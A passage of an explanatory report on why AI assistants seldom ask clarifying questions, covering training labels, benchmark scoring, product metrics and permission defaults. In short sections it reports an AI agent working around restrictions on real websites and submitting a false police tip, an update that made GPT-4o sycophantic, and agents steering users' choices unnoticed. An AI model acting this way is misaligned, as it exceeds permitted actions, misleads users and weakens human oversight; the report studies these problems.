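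On the four analytical choices, people chose the agent's option 86% of the time. A coin flip had determined which option the agent favoured, so someone who ignored the agent would have matched it 50% of the time on average. The agent's preference must therefore have changed at least 36 of every 100 choices. People were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative.

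The effect on the final recommendation was much less certain. An agent that leaned towards one recommendation raised that recommendation's share by 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But the earlier choices may have shaped the recommendation indirectly. In an unplanned analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations just from the options the agent had favoured on the analytical choices, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation.

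Most analysts didn't seem to notice how much they had followed the agent. They remembered most of their choices correctly, and more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. If a company had asked these users whether they felt in control, their answers would have been reassuring but rather misleading.

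This matters most when Claude Code stops to offer a choice between approaches, which is its most common kind of stop. If the agent says which approach it prefers, users may choose that one most of the time. They then spend time answering a question, but the agent does roughly what it would have done without asking, so it has not really deferred to them.

An analyst with no strong view could sensibly follow the agent, as they might a colleague, because both options were defensible and the agent gave honest reasons for the one it favoured. Herdagdelen and colleagues can't say how many people were persuaded and how many just went along. The analysts had nothing at stake in a fictional cooperative and only an hour to finish, so they had less reason to resist than they would in their own research.

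The analysts also had no private knowledge about the farms. The programmer with the old files may remember spending two days on the measurements in "old_results", and would probably keep them even if the agent recommended deletion. People will probably follow an agent's recommendation less often when it asks about their own wishes than when it asks them to choose a statistical method. The 86% is therefore a poor estimate for clarifying questions about what a user wants.

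The trial was also limited to one task, one model and 50 people, and KIberblick points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The agent stated a preference on every choice. There was no comparison group whose agent simply listed the two options, so the trial can't show how often people would have decided for themselves without hearing the agent's preference.

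An agent could ask an open question, get a clear answer and still change the user's mind with its next message. Some analysts had already taken a side on one of the four choices, and Herdagdelen and colleagues estimate that the agent's preference raised the rate of switching sides by 53 percentage points.

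## How training and benchmarks reward answering over asking

In most of the experiments with language models, people accepted a few relevant questions, so impatient users can't be the only reason assistants seldom ask. Developers influence how often an assistant asks before any customer uses it, through preference labels and the benchmarks (standard tests) they use to compare models. Both are usually based on one reply at a time, before a clarifying question has led to anything useful.

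### Judging a question before its answer

Suppose a rater is comparing two responses to "Recommend a film for tonight". One lists five thrillers, and the other asks who will be watching. The rater didn't write the request and doesn't know that it came from someone with a six-year-old. The thrillers look helpful, and the rater never sees the better list that the question would have led to. If raters often choose the thrillers, training on their choices teaches the assistant to guess instead of asking.

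As mentioned earlier, Herlihy and colleagues suspect that judging single responses makes chatbots answer too readily. They contrast two objectives:

Best for users: maximise the average of U(goal, whole conversation)

Standard training: maximise the average of U(goal, request, one response)

U is the value to the user, and the goal includes whatever the user left out of the request. Herlihy and colleagues also suspect that training examples contain too many simple, complete requests, which would give a model little practice with requests where a question would help.

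Their experiments support part of this account. They had a language model classify 600 requests from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and it labeled more than 23% as lacking something essential. OpenAI's GPT-4 usually answered such requests directly. In a test with simulated film-watchers, a chatbot that began with a question scored zero on the first turn because it had recommended nothing. By the second turn it outscored one that recommended films immediately, so judging only the first turn can reverse the ranking.

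That doesn't show human raters caused GPT-4's tendency, because Herlihy and colleagues did not examine the labels behind GPT-4. They also assumed that users would answer questions willingly and truthfully. They estimated effort by counting the words in the chatbot's response, which made questions the least demanding kind of response on average. But a word count leaves out the thought a user puts into answering a question.

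Models may acquire part of their habit of answering instead of asking before preference training. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which models tended to follow instructions even before they were trained to, probably because they had learned from so many instructional articles. If so, raters are reinforcing an existing tendency. Measuring how often the same model asks questions before and after preference training would help show how much the raters' labels add.

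### Letting the rater answer first

*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) proposed a remedy in which raters answer the assistant's question, see its next reply, and only then judge whether they got what they wanted. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini each assumed one meaning of the word "football" without checking.

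Five raters might compare responses to the request "How long is a football match?" Three of them mean association football, which lasts 90 minutes, and two mean American football, which has 60 minutes of playing time. Under the standard scheme, they judge the responses as they stand. "90 minutes" will probably win the majority label because it gives three raters the answer they wanted, while a clarifying question hasn't yet given anyone an answer. The model then learns to assume association football.

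Under the future-turn scheme, the raters judge where each response leads:

| First response | Final answer | Raters satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| "90 minutes" | 90 minutes for everyone | 3 of 5 |
| "60 minutes" | 60 minutes for everyone | 2 of 5 |
| "Association or American football?" | 90 or 60 minutes, as each rater meant | 5 of 5 |
| "Do you mean a professional match?" | 90 minutes for everyone | 3 of 5 |

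The question about the type of football now scores higher than the direct answer, "90 minutes". The question about professional matches ties with it, and Zhang and colleagues award ties to the direct answer, so the model learns not to ask that question. If everyone had meant the same sport, a correct direct answer would have satisfied all five raters, and no question could have scored higher. The scheme also discourages questions when the model can't use the reply. A model that knew nothing about American football would satisfy only three raters even after asking which type of football they meant, so the direct answer would win the tie.

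The scheme accounts for the user's time only through its tie rule. If asking satisfies four raters and guessing satisfies three, asking wins, even though all five raters had to answer the question. In terms of the earlier ask-or-guess rule, the scheme approves a question whenever q is greater than p, however small the benefit. A developer who wanted to protect users' time could require a wider margin.

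Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on three small open models, using 1,960 factual questions that people had originally typed into Google. They did not recruit raters. Instead they simulated them, using the different answers that human annotators had already given to each question. The scores below are out of 100 and combine how many of the model's answers were right with how many of the expected answers it found:

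| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers at once | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained only on example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, with single-reply labels added | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, with future-turn labels added | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, with future-turn labels | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Models that always asked a question scored four to five points higher with future-turn labels than with the better of the two other methods. This suggests that single-reply labels are a poor guide to which question is useful. It can't show whether raters prefer answers over questions, because in this comparison the single-reply labels only ranked questions against other questions. Zhang and colleagues say they are speculating about that preference.

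The gains may also be overstated, because the simulated user knew the right answer when it replied. Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that contained the answer, but others could still have held hints that a person who really wanted to know couldn't give. Such hints may help explain why always asking raised Llama 3's score even on unambiguous questions, from 31.2 to 42.9, though Zhang and colleagues take the increase as a sign that clarifying questions help a model find the right answer in general.

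The models that chose whether to ask are closer to what a product needs, but their gains were smaller. They asked for clarification on 56–61% of the questions and scored three to four points higher than models that always answered. Llama 2's choices matched human judgements of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices.

Researchers have since tried other ways of looking beyond the first reply. In Darji and Lutellier's 2025 experiment, students compared finished conversations, in effect providing human future-turn labels, and mostly favoured the answers that followed clarification. Shaikh and colleagues trained a model to predict, from the request alone, whether the user would later have to correct the assistant, and suggested using that prediction as a training reward. Developers could also learn from the ratings of live users, who see what happens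 next. But *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, May 2026) still called for training that rewards clarifying questions, which suggests that such training had not become routine.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring favours a guess

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. If a model has probability p of being right, a guess earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and compare the model to a student who answers every question on a multiple-choice exam. They point out that right-or-wrong scoring also gives no credit for requesting clarification.

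"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, in which a model's change to a program must pass a set of tests. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades each reply from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer with invented details.

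Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for errors and stating the deduction in the question. If a model should answer only when its confidence is above a threshold t, a wrong answer should lose t/(1 − t) points. A guess then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.75, an error loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint gives 2 by mistake.) A model that is 80% likely to be right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 by answering, so it should answer. One that is 70% likely to be right would earn −0.2, so it should respond "I don't know". An error loses 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9.

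In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how the choice of scoring changes which model looks better. They gave 4,326 short factual questions to four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They then tried a simple safeguard, having the model answer twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed.

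With Gemini 3 Pro, the safeguard cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but it cut right answers from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would see a drop of ten percentage points. With one point deducted for each error, the score rose from 0.43 to 0.52. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. With 3 or 9 points deducted for each error, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

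Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, methods and models partly by benchmark scores, so the scoring influences how products behave. That is plausible, but the experiment shows only that the safer version would look worse when scored on accuracy. It does not show that a company has rejected a safer model for this reason.

The argument applies less directly to clarifying questions than to abstention. Kalai and colleagues' 2025 proof leaves out ambiguous requests, such as a question about phones from someone who means landlines but gets an answer about mobiles. It also matters whether anyone is there to reply. Suppose a model guesses the user's meaning correctly 60% of the time and would be right 95% of the time after a clarifying question. These are its average scores under four kinds of test:

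| Test | Guess | "I don't know" | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deduction, nobody replies | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 points off for errors, nobody replies | −0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| No deduction, a simulated user replies | 0.60 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 3 points off for errors, a simulated user replies | −0.60 | 0 | 0.80 |

Deducting points for wrong answers stops guessing from scoring best, but asking still scores no better than giving up. Adding a user who replies makes asking the best choice even without the deduction, so for clarifying questions, the missing user is a bigger problem than the missing penalty. The benchmark should also deduct something for each question, because otherwise a model that asks about everything would do well.

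A test discourages a model from asking for clarification it needs when it contains ambiguous questions and accepts only some of the reasonable answers. A test made up of complete questions doesn't have this problem, because the model never needs to ask. Natural Questions, a widely used collection of Google searches, probably did have it. According to Zhang and colleagues, annotators who went back over a subset of the collection judged about 56% of those questions ambiguous.

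Developers often use the same right-or-wrong scoring as a reward in training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, note that such rewards don't penalise guessing and often make a model's confidence less accurate. They have the model state how likely it is to be right, and add a term to the reward:

reward = correct − (stated confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right 60% of the time receives an average reward of 0.36 if it states 60% confidence, but only 0.20 if it states 100%. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward by averaging over many possible thresholds. The trained model can then abstain whenever its stated confidence is below the threshold for the task. Neither method teaches a model what to ask, but accurate confidence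 gives it a better estimate of p.

### How often models ask

Shaikh and colleagues analysed real conversations with chatbots that ran on OpenAI's models. The assistants asked for or offered clarification in 2% of their turns, compared with 6% for users. Users and assistants have different jobs, so this gap doesn't necessarily mean the assistants clarified too little. In another dataset, people who played the assistant and helped others with their tasks also clarified in only 2% of their turns.

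Rewordings and corrections made up about 23% of users' turns with the chatbots, but 7% with the human assistants. The chatbots gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the humans. Shaikh and colleagues caution that the tasks in the three collections differed, but the pattern suggests that people can be understood even when they rarely clarify, whereas the chatbots often covered several possibilities at length and left users to make corrections.

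The team used these conversations to build RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 requests. The right first move for each request is to clarify, to follow up, or to do neither. The seven models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23% accuracy, below the 33% expected from choosing at random. About a quarter of the requests needed neither move, so a model that never asked anything would score about 25%. The tested models behaved almost exactly like this, choosing correctly on 96% of the requests that needed neither move and 2% of the rest.

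RIFTS's standard for which requests need clarification is debatable, though. The team identified these requests by predicting how the user would continue the conversation, and one of them is "What causes tailbone pain?" A general answer could be useful immediately, and the user could add details afterwards.

Models may not ask for clarification even when they can tell that a request is ambiguous. Su and Cardie gave ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. Most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to classify them, but when asked to answer, even the models most inclined to seek clarification did so for only about 5% of them. The models asked even less when they were also given relevant Wikipedia passages.

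The gap between recognising and asking is probably smaller than those figures suggest. The models had instructions to answer directly, so asking a question meant disobeying them. Many models also labelled clear questions ambiguous, which inflates their success at spotting the ambiguous ones.

When a test presents asking as an option, models ask far more. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ClarifyMT-Bench*, had ten models choose between asking and answering in 6,120 simulated conversations. Every conversation began with an ambiguous request, so the model should have asked. The simulated user then gave one of six kinds of reply. After a vague reply the model should have asked again, but after a precise reply, or a refusal to say more, it should have answered. These are the percentages of correct choices for five of the models:

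| Model | Asks at first | Asks again after a vague reply | Answers after a precise reply | Answers after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 82% | 69% | 41% |
| o3 | 72% | 73% | 56% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89% | 96% | 49% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 95% | 37% | 36% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 87% | 37% | 97% | 73% |

Luo and colleagues conclude that models ask too little, which is true of the small Qwen model after a vague reply. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked again after 63% of precise replies, and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept questioning 85% of the users who had refused to say more. Some questions after a precise reply may have been sensible, because one reply doesn't always supply everything a task needs. Asking again after a refusal, however, is the kind of pressing that was associated with greater doubt among the young adults in the career trial.

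Their scoring method may also exaggerate how much worse models do as conversations get longer. They seem to count a conversation as correct at the second turn only if the model chose correctly on both turns. For o3, the second-turn accuracy they report is 46.1%, which equals 71.8% on the first turn multiplied by 64.2% on the second. Scores counted this way fall even if the model is no worse at the second decision than at the first.

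Agents also vary in how often they ask users questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* describes a test in which three models each did 100 sessions of underspecified office tasks, with a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through its actions, and Claude asked halfway through. By then, an agent told to delete "old files" may already have deleted some that the user wanted to keep.

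Gemini 2.5 Flash asked most readily in Luo and colleagues' conversations, while its successor never asked in the office tasks. Both the models and the tasks differed, so this isn't evidence that Google trained its models to stop asking. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was in both tests, asked at the start of 75% of the ambiguous conversations but at any point in only 23% of the office sessions. These rates seem to depend heavily on whether the test makes the model choose between asking and answering or leaves it to ask unprompted. The second setup is closer to how people use agents. All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

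### Giving credit for asking

Some newer tests try to give agents credit for asking questions. *AM-Bench* (2026) evaluates agents on underspecified tasks. If an agent asks for clarification, the benchmark replaces that run's score with the same agent's average from three runs with complete instructions. An agent that succeeds in 40% of tasks by guessing and 80% with complete instructions would therefore score 0.8 on a run in which it asks.

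This avoids scoring a question as a failure, but it assumes that the question obtains all the missing information. *AM-Bench* also counts requests for approval or permission as clarification, so an agent that asks "May I edit this file?" could get the same credit as one that asks which file the user means. Optional follow-up offers don't count, so the benchmark doesn't reward prolonging the conversation.

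A model must also be able to use the answer it gets. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 423 conversations with a simulated user who answers clarifying questions. They tried to detect from a model's internal activity when it needed more information from the user, and had it ask at those points. Its success came within 0.08 of its success with perfect information about when to ask. Yet across four open models, this method did not reliably beat letting the model respond as usual. They conclude that most of the remaining gap comes from how models use clarifications rather than from failing to detect when they are needed.

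Zhang and colleagues had seen a similar weakness in 2024. Their main results used one model to ask the question and another to answer after the user replied. When they merged the two into a single model, Llama 2's score fell from 32.8 to 28.7. A model that uses replies poorly has a low q in the ask-or-guess rule, so training it to ask more often could annoy users more without helping them much more.

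## Whether product metrics and competition push against asking

Preference labels and benchmarks can make a model reluctant to ask, but its developer still decides which version to release and with which settings. The argument that commercial pressure pushes those decisions away from asking rests on four claims:

1. Users notice a delay more than a mistake that nobody points out.
2. Product metrics record what users notice.
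3. Companies change their products to improve their metrics.
4. Customers leave for rivals whose assistants ask less.

Either metrics or competition could push products away from asking without the other. A company with no rivals could still tune its assistant to misleading metrics, and a company that ignored its metrics could still lose customers. But both pressures depend on users minding a question more than the mistake it could have prevented.

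### Whether people notice delays more than mistakes

Users are much more likely to notice a question that stops the work until they answer than a mistake, even one on the screen. Anthropic describes a study in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

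The testers had no files of their own to lose, so people may be more careful at work. But if most of the testers approved a dangerous command they could read, users probably miss many mistakes that no prompt shows, such as the loss of "old_results".

People pay much more attention when an agent shows them a plan than when it asks for permission. Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its permission prompts. Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so the 3% doesn't prove that people aren't reading them. The 39% suggests that many users will stop and correct an agent when they care about the decision. Similarly, users interrupted Claude Code more often to correct it or supply missing context than because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. The claim that users notice delays more than mistakes is therefore most plausible for mistakes that stay hidden until later.

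### What the metrics count

Suppose a coding agent works for 10 minutes on each task like the folder clean-up. As in the earlier example, it gets 80% of tasks right by guessing and 95% by asking, a question takes 2 minutes, and a mistake takes 40 minutes to repair. These are the averages per task:

| | Agent guesses | Agent asks |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the agent reports that it has finished | 10 minutes | 12 minutes |
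| Time including the user's repairs | 18 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Messages the user sends before the agent finishes | 1 | 2 |

A company that measures time only until the agent reports success would conclude that asking makes each task take 20% longer. If it also counted the time spent on repairs, it would conclude that asking cuts the time by 22%. Repair time is harder to measure because the programmer may restore the files from a backup without using the agent again.

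The number of messages can count for or against a question. A team that wants users to finish quickly would treat the extra message as wasted effort, while a team that wants people to spend more time in a chatbot would welcome it. The likely effect also depends on the kind of message:

| Metric | Clarifying question | Permission prompt | Follow-up offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the agent finishes | Worse | Worse | Unchanged |
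| Turns per task | Worse | Usually unchanged | Worse if the user accepts |
| Rating before the user sees a result | Often worse | Often worse | Doesn't apply |
| Messages sent or time spent in a chat | Better | Little change | Better |
| Tasks done correctly | Better if the answer prevents a mistake | Better if the user reads it | Unchanged |
| Customers who stay for months | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

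If a company rewards time spent in a chat, its assistant is more likely to make extra follow-up offers than to ask extra clarifying questions, because it can end every reply with an offer but can sensibly ask a clarifying question only when a request is unclear.

Companies publish little about the metrics they use, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually detailed. Before releasing a promising model, OpenAI tests it on a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies shown side by side, and "usage patterns". OpenAI doesn't explain whether "usage patterns" means more messages, longer sessions or people coming back the next day, so this measure could reward or penalise asking questions.

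### How user ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic

OpenAI published those details to explain a mistake. On 25 April 2025, it finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including one that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour replies that agree with them. In its first account, which a user reposted on the company's forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted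 for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

OpenAI's metrics showed no problem before the launch. Its automated tests generally looked good, and the few users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk and its Model Spec discouraged the behaviour. It gave the users' ratings more weight than the testers' doubts and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

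The GPT-4o update is good evidence that favourable ratings can lead a company to make a change it soon regrets. It is only indirect evidence about questions, because OpenAI doesn't report that the update made GPT-4o ask fewer of them. Ratings could also lead a company to undervalue clarifying questions, since a question demands effort immediately and helps later. But thumbs-up ratings could favour asking if users wait for the finished answer before rating.

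Two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI edited the system prompt to correct the mistake, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. It also promised to hold back future launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when tests on users look good. So a company can overrule its metrics, at least once it knows what problems to look for.

A loss of clarifying questions would be harder to spot than flattery, which many people can recognise in a single reply. People can't tell from one confident answer that the assistant was unsure and should have asked. Unless a company specifically tests for missing questions, the problem could last much longer than GPT-4o's flattery did.

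### What developers' guidance tells agents to do

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers who build on its models, describes GPT-6 Astra as more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification instead of making an assumption. This is the opposite of what one would expect if commercial pressure steadily discouraged questions. OpenAI designed the model to ask when the answer could materially change the result, which is close to the value-of-information rule.

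OpenAI warns developers that the model may stop when users expect it to make reasonable assumptions and carry on. To prevent this, OpenAI supplies sample instructions for the model to "bias towards action", except where an action is clearly destructive or irreversible, and to treat phrases such as "can you…" and "help me…" as orders to do the work. It also suggests that the model complete whatever the user has already authorised before asking anything, so that the user can approve a concrete result. OpenAI says this often leads to quicker completion.

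That advice suits some tasks better than others. An agent cleaning up a folder could safely list files and then ask which to delete. But if someone requests a 30-page report on "the merger" and their company has been through two, the agent should ask which one they mean before writing it.

OpenAI has thus made its model more likely to ask, but has also given its customers an easy way to reverse the change. If a business copies the sample instructions into its own product, the assistant there will ask less than GPT-6 Astra does by default. OpenAI doesn't report how many businesses do this. Its guidance for GPT-5.5, an earlier model, left developers a similar choice, advising them to specify when a coding agent should continue and when it should ask for help.

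There are good reasons to let customers choose. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI observed that a single default couldn't capture every preference among the 500 million people using ChatGPT each week. However, the business that sets an agent's instructions isn't always the one affected by its guesses.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* offers developers two opposite instructions for handling unclear requests. One tells Claude to infer the most useful action and take it, using its tools to look up missing details. The other tells Claude to provide information and recommendations, and to change nothing until the user explicitly asks. For Claude Opus 4.6, which might otherwise delete files or post to outside services without checking, Anthropic also supplies an instruction to ask before doing anything destructive, hard to reverse or visible to other people.

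Anthropic discourages questions more strongly when an agent works unattended. *Prompting Claude Fable 5* includes an instruction that tells such agents the user isn't watching and that asking "Shall I…?" will block the work. Under this instruction, the model should go ahead with reversible actions that follow from the original request, and stop only when it needs something that only the user can provide. This needn't reflect impatience, because a question is of little use when nobody is there to answer it. The same guide also recommends giving the model a very difficult task and having it ask clarifying questions before it starts.

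Longer tasks make those early questions more valuable. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that Claude has to guess what the user wants whenever the instructions don't cover something, and that this happens more often when there is more work to do. A company that sells agents for overnight jobs therefore has a commercial reason to make them ask good questions before they start.

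The guidance shows what companies recommend, which may differ from what their models do. It also gives some idea of what customers complain about. OpenAI lists "unnecessary approval pauses" among the issues developers may run into when they switch to GPT-6. Anthropic's list of topics for Claude Fable 5.2, a model from November 2026, includes approvals and "caution that builds up". OpenAI clearly expects some customers to find its newest models too hesitant, and Anthropic probably does too. Neither company cites figures on lost customers to support its advice.

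### Why Anthropic stopped asking for permission by default

Permission prompts have a clearer history. In 2025, Claude Code users had to approve edits and commands by default, according to AI Agent Index's *Claude Code*. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced an optional auto mode, which replaces most prompts with an automated check. It made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

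Anthropic's original explanation was largely about convenience. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) says that frequent approval requests meant users couldn't "kick off a large task and walk away".

Many users were already avoiding the permission prompts when Anthropic changed the default. By then, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and about 62% of users had tried that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. About half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule to allow some shell commands automatically, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

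For these people, the realistic alternative to auto mode was often no check at all, so Anthropic could argue that fewer prompts would make its product safer. In the study with 1,053 testers, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while people refused 13.6%. But Anthropic acknowledged when it built auto mode that someone who reads every prompt would arguably be worse off with it, because the check sometimes allows actions that a careful person would refuse.

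The change was also commercially attractive. Anthropic reports that auto mode users among its Team and Enterprise customers produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). It doesn't mention assigning people to auto mode at random, so developers who chose it may already have been more productive or had work that suited it better. More pull requests also don't necessarily mean more useful work, since somebody has to review them.

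Business customers gave similar reasons. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, one customer describes an agent that ran from 10 p.m. until 5 a.m. and had three pull requests ready in the morning. An employee of the software company Gusto said permission fatigue had slowed his team down. Anthropic selected these customers for a promotional article, so their accounts don't show how typical such experiences are.

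Anthropic seems more likely to have been attracted by selling a product that gets more done overnight than by charging for more usage. Agents use more computing when they don't stop, so customers who pay by usage spend more. But Anthropic began the change with subscription plans and left auto mode optional for customers who pay by usage through its API.

This is the clearest public case in which users' weariness helped change a default, but it concerns permission prompts rather than clarifying questions. Users reject plans at a high rate, so Anthropic has little reason to think they want to be left out of larger decisions.

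### Whether users would leave an assistant that admits ignorance

In 2025, Wei Xing, an assistant professor at the University of Sheffield, predicted that people used to confident answers would probably abandon ChatGPT if it admitted ignorance on even 30% of questions. Xing was responding to the proposal by Kalai and colleagues to deduct points for wrong answers, so that models abstain when they are unsure. Xing accepted that this would reduce false statements. The article was published in The Conversation and also appeared in Live Science as *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*.

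Xing also argued that checking whether an answer is certain enough takes extra computation, so quick, overconfident replies are cheaper. Better chips might make both kinds of reply cheaper, but the overconfident one would still need less computation. In the version published by Stuff, Xing concludes that the business incentives in consumer AI are "fundamentally misaligned with reducing hallucinations".

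When Kalai and colleagues later tested the answer-twice safeguard, Gemini 3 Pro left about 30% of the questions unanswered, which is very close to Xing's scenario. Out of every 100 questions, a user would have lost 10 right answers and avoided 19 wrong ones. That trade benefits the user if a wrong answer does more than about half (10/19) as much harm as a right answer does good. Someone settling an argument in a pub might prefer the guesses, but someone checking a medicine dose almost certainly wouldn't. Answering twice also takes roughly double the computation, which supports Xing's point about expense.

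The experiment used factual questions that were hard even for a leading model. People also ask chatbots to draft emails, explain articles and fix code, so an ordinary user would probably see "I don't know" much less than 30% of the time. A company could also adjust the threshold so that its chatbot abstains readily on medical questions and guesses more freely in a quiz.

Even if Xing is right about abstention, users might tolerate clarifying questions. An assistant that says "I don't know" gives them no answer, while one that asks a question can still answer soon afterward. In the experiments described earlier, most people accepted a few relevant questions.

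No public experiment has linked clarifying questions to retention or revenue. AI companies could measure the effect with a longer version of the test OpenAI ran before the GPT-4o update, and they may already have done so. People outside those companies can still only guess whether customers leave for competing assistants that ask fewer questions.

### What pushes companies towards asking

Mistakes harm a company when customers can see them and know whom to blame. *New sources of inaccuracy*, a paper on false statements by AI systems, cites an Air Canada chatbot that misled a customer and OpenAI's Whisper, which invented content in transcripts of medical conversations. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate the customer and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The sum was small, but other companies could conclude from the ruling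 that they too might be held responsible for what their chatbots tell customers.

A clarifying question would probably not have prevented either error, because the systems got facts wrong rather than misunderstanding a request. But an agent that acts on a misread request exposes its owner to much the same risk. If it pays the wrong supplier, for example, the loss appears in the accounts and somebody has to explain it.

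Anthropic is therefore much stricter about payments than about editing files. It recommends instructing Claude never to send money, even when a person says they have checked and approved the payment. Claude prepares the request for a person to release. If a business does want an agent to send payments, Anthropic advises having a person approve each one. It also warns that the written instruction doesn't enforce anything, so the approval step has to be in the software.

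Business buyers can favour caution for another reason. The administrator who chooses an AI tool may never see its prompts, but may be held responsible if it deletes a database. When Anthropic changed the default on its other plans, it kept auto mode optional for Enterprise customers to give administrators time to review it. It also let administrators turn auto mode off for their whole organisation. Some businesses still wanted fewer interruptions. Garner Health, for example, switched auto mode on for all 550 of its employees.

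Some professional customers may also pay for an assistant that points out gaps. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI quotes an executive at Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, praising the model because it "surfaces unsupported assumptions". The testimonial is weak evidence of how the model behaves, but better evidence of what OpenAI thinks lawyers want to buy. Lawyers have a reason to want this, since they can lose a case by relying on an unsupported assumption.

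Developers also publicly commit to having their assistants defer to users. In February 2026, six months before it made auto mode the default, Anthropic said that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and it encouraged other developers to do the same. In the same article, it argued that agents could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. The two positions are compatible if an agent works alone for longer but stops when it is really unsure. They could still conflict when a product team has to decide how unsure an agent must be before it stops to ask.

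Microsoft went further in a draft code of conduct for its own models, which THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and it must fail a task rather than work around the rules. A product team that followed this would have to accept completing fewer tasks. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and intended a revised version to guide development from 2027, so the draft can't explain how any current product behaves.

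In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune reported that one model had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders.

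Anthropic considered the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The incidents show that an agent that carries on without asking can cause its developer far more trouble than the few minutes' delay of a question. But they happened during tests and internal use, so they aren't evidence that impatient customers had made Claude less willing to stop.

Liability, cautious buyers and the risk of public embarrassment mostly give companies a reason to keep questions that could prevent large losses traceable to the product. If an agent guesses wrong about which of two charts a user wanted and wastes an hour of their time, nobody sues and the press doesn't report it. Commercial pressure against asking is probably strongest for ordinary tasks like this, where each mistake is too small to attract attention but the combined loss could be large.

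### How much the leading models differ

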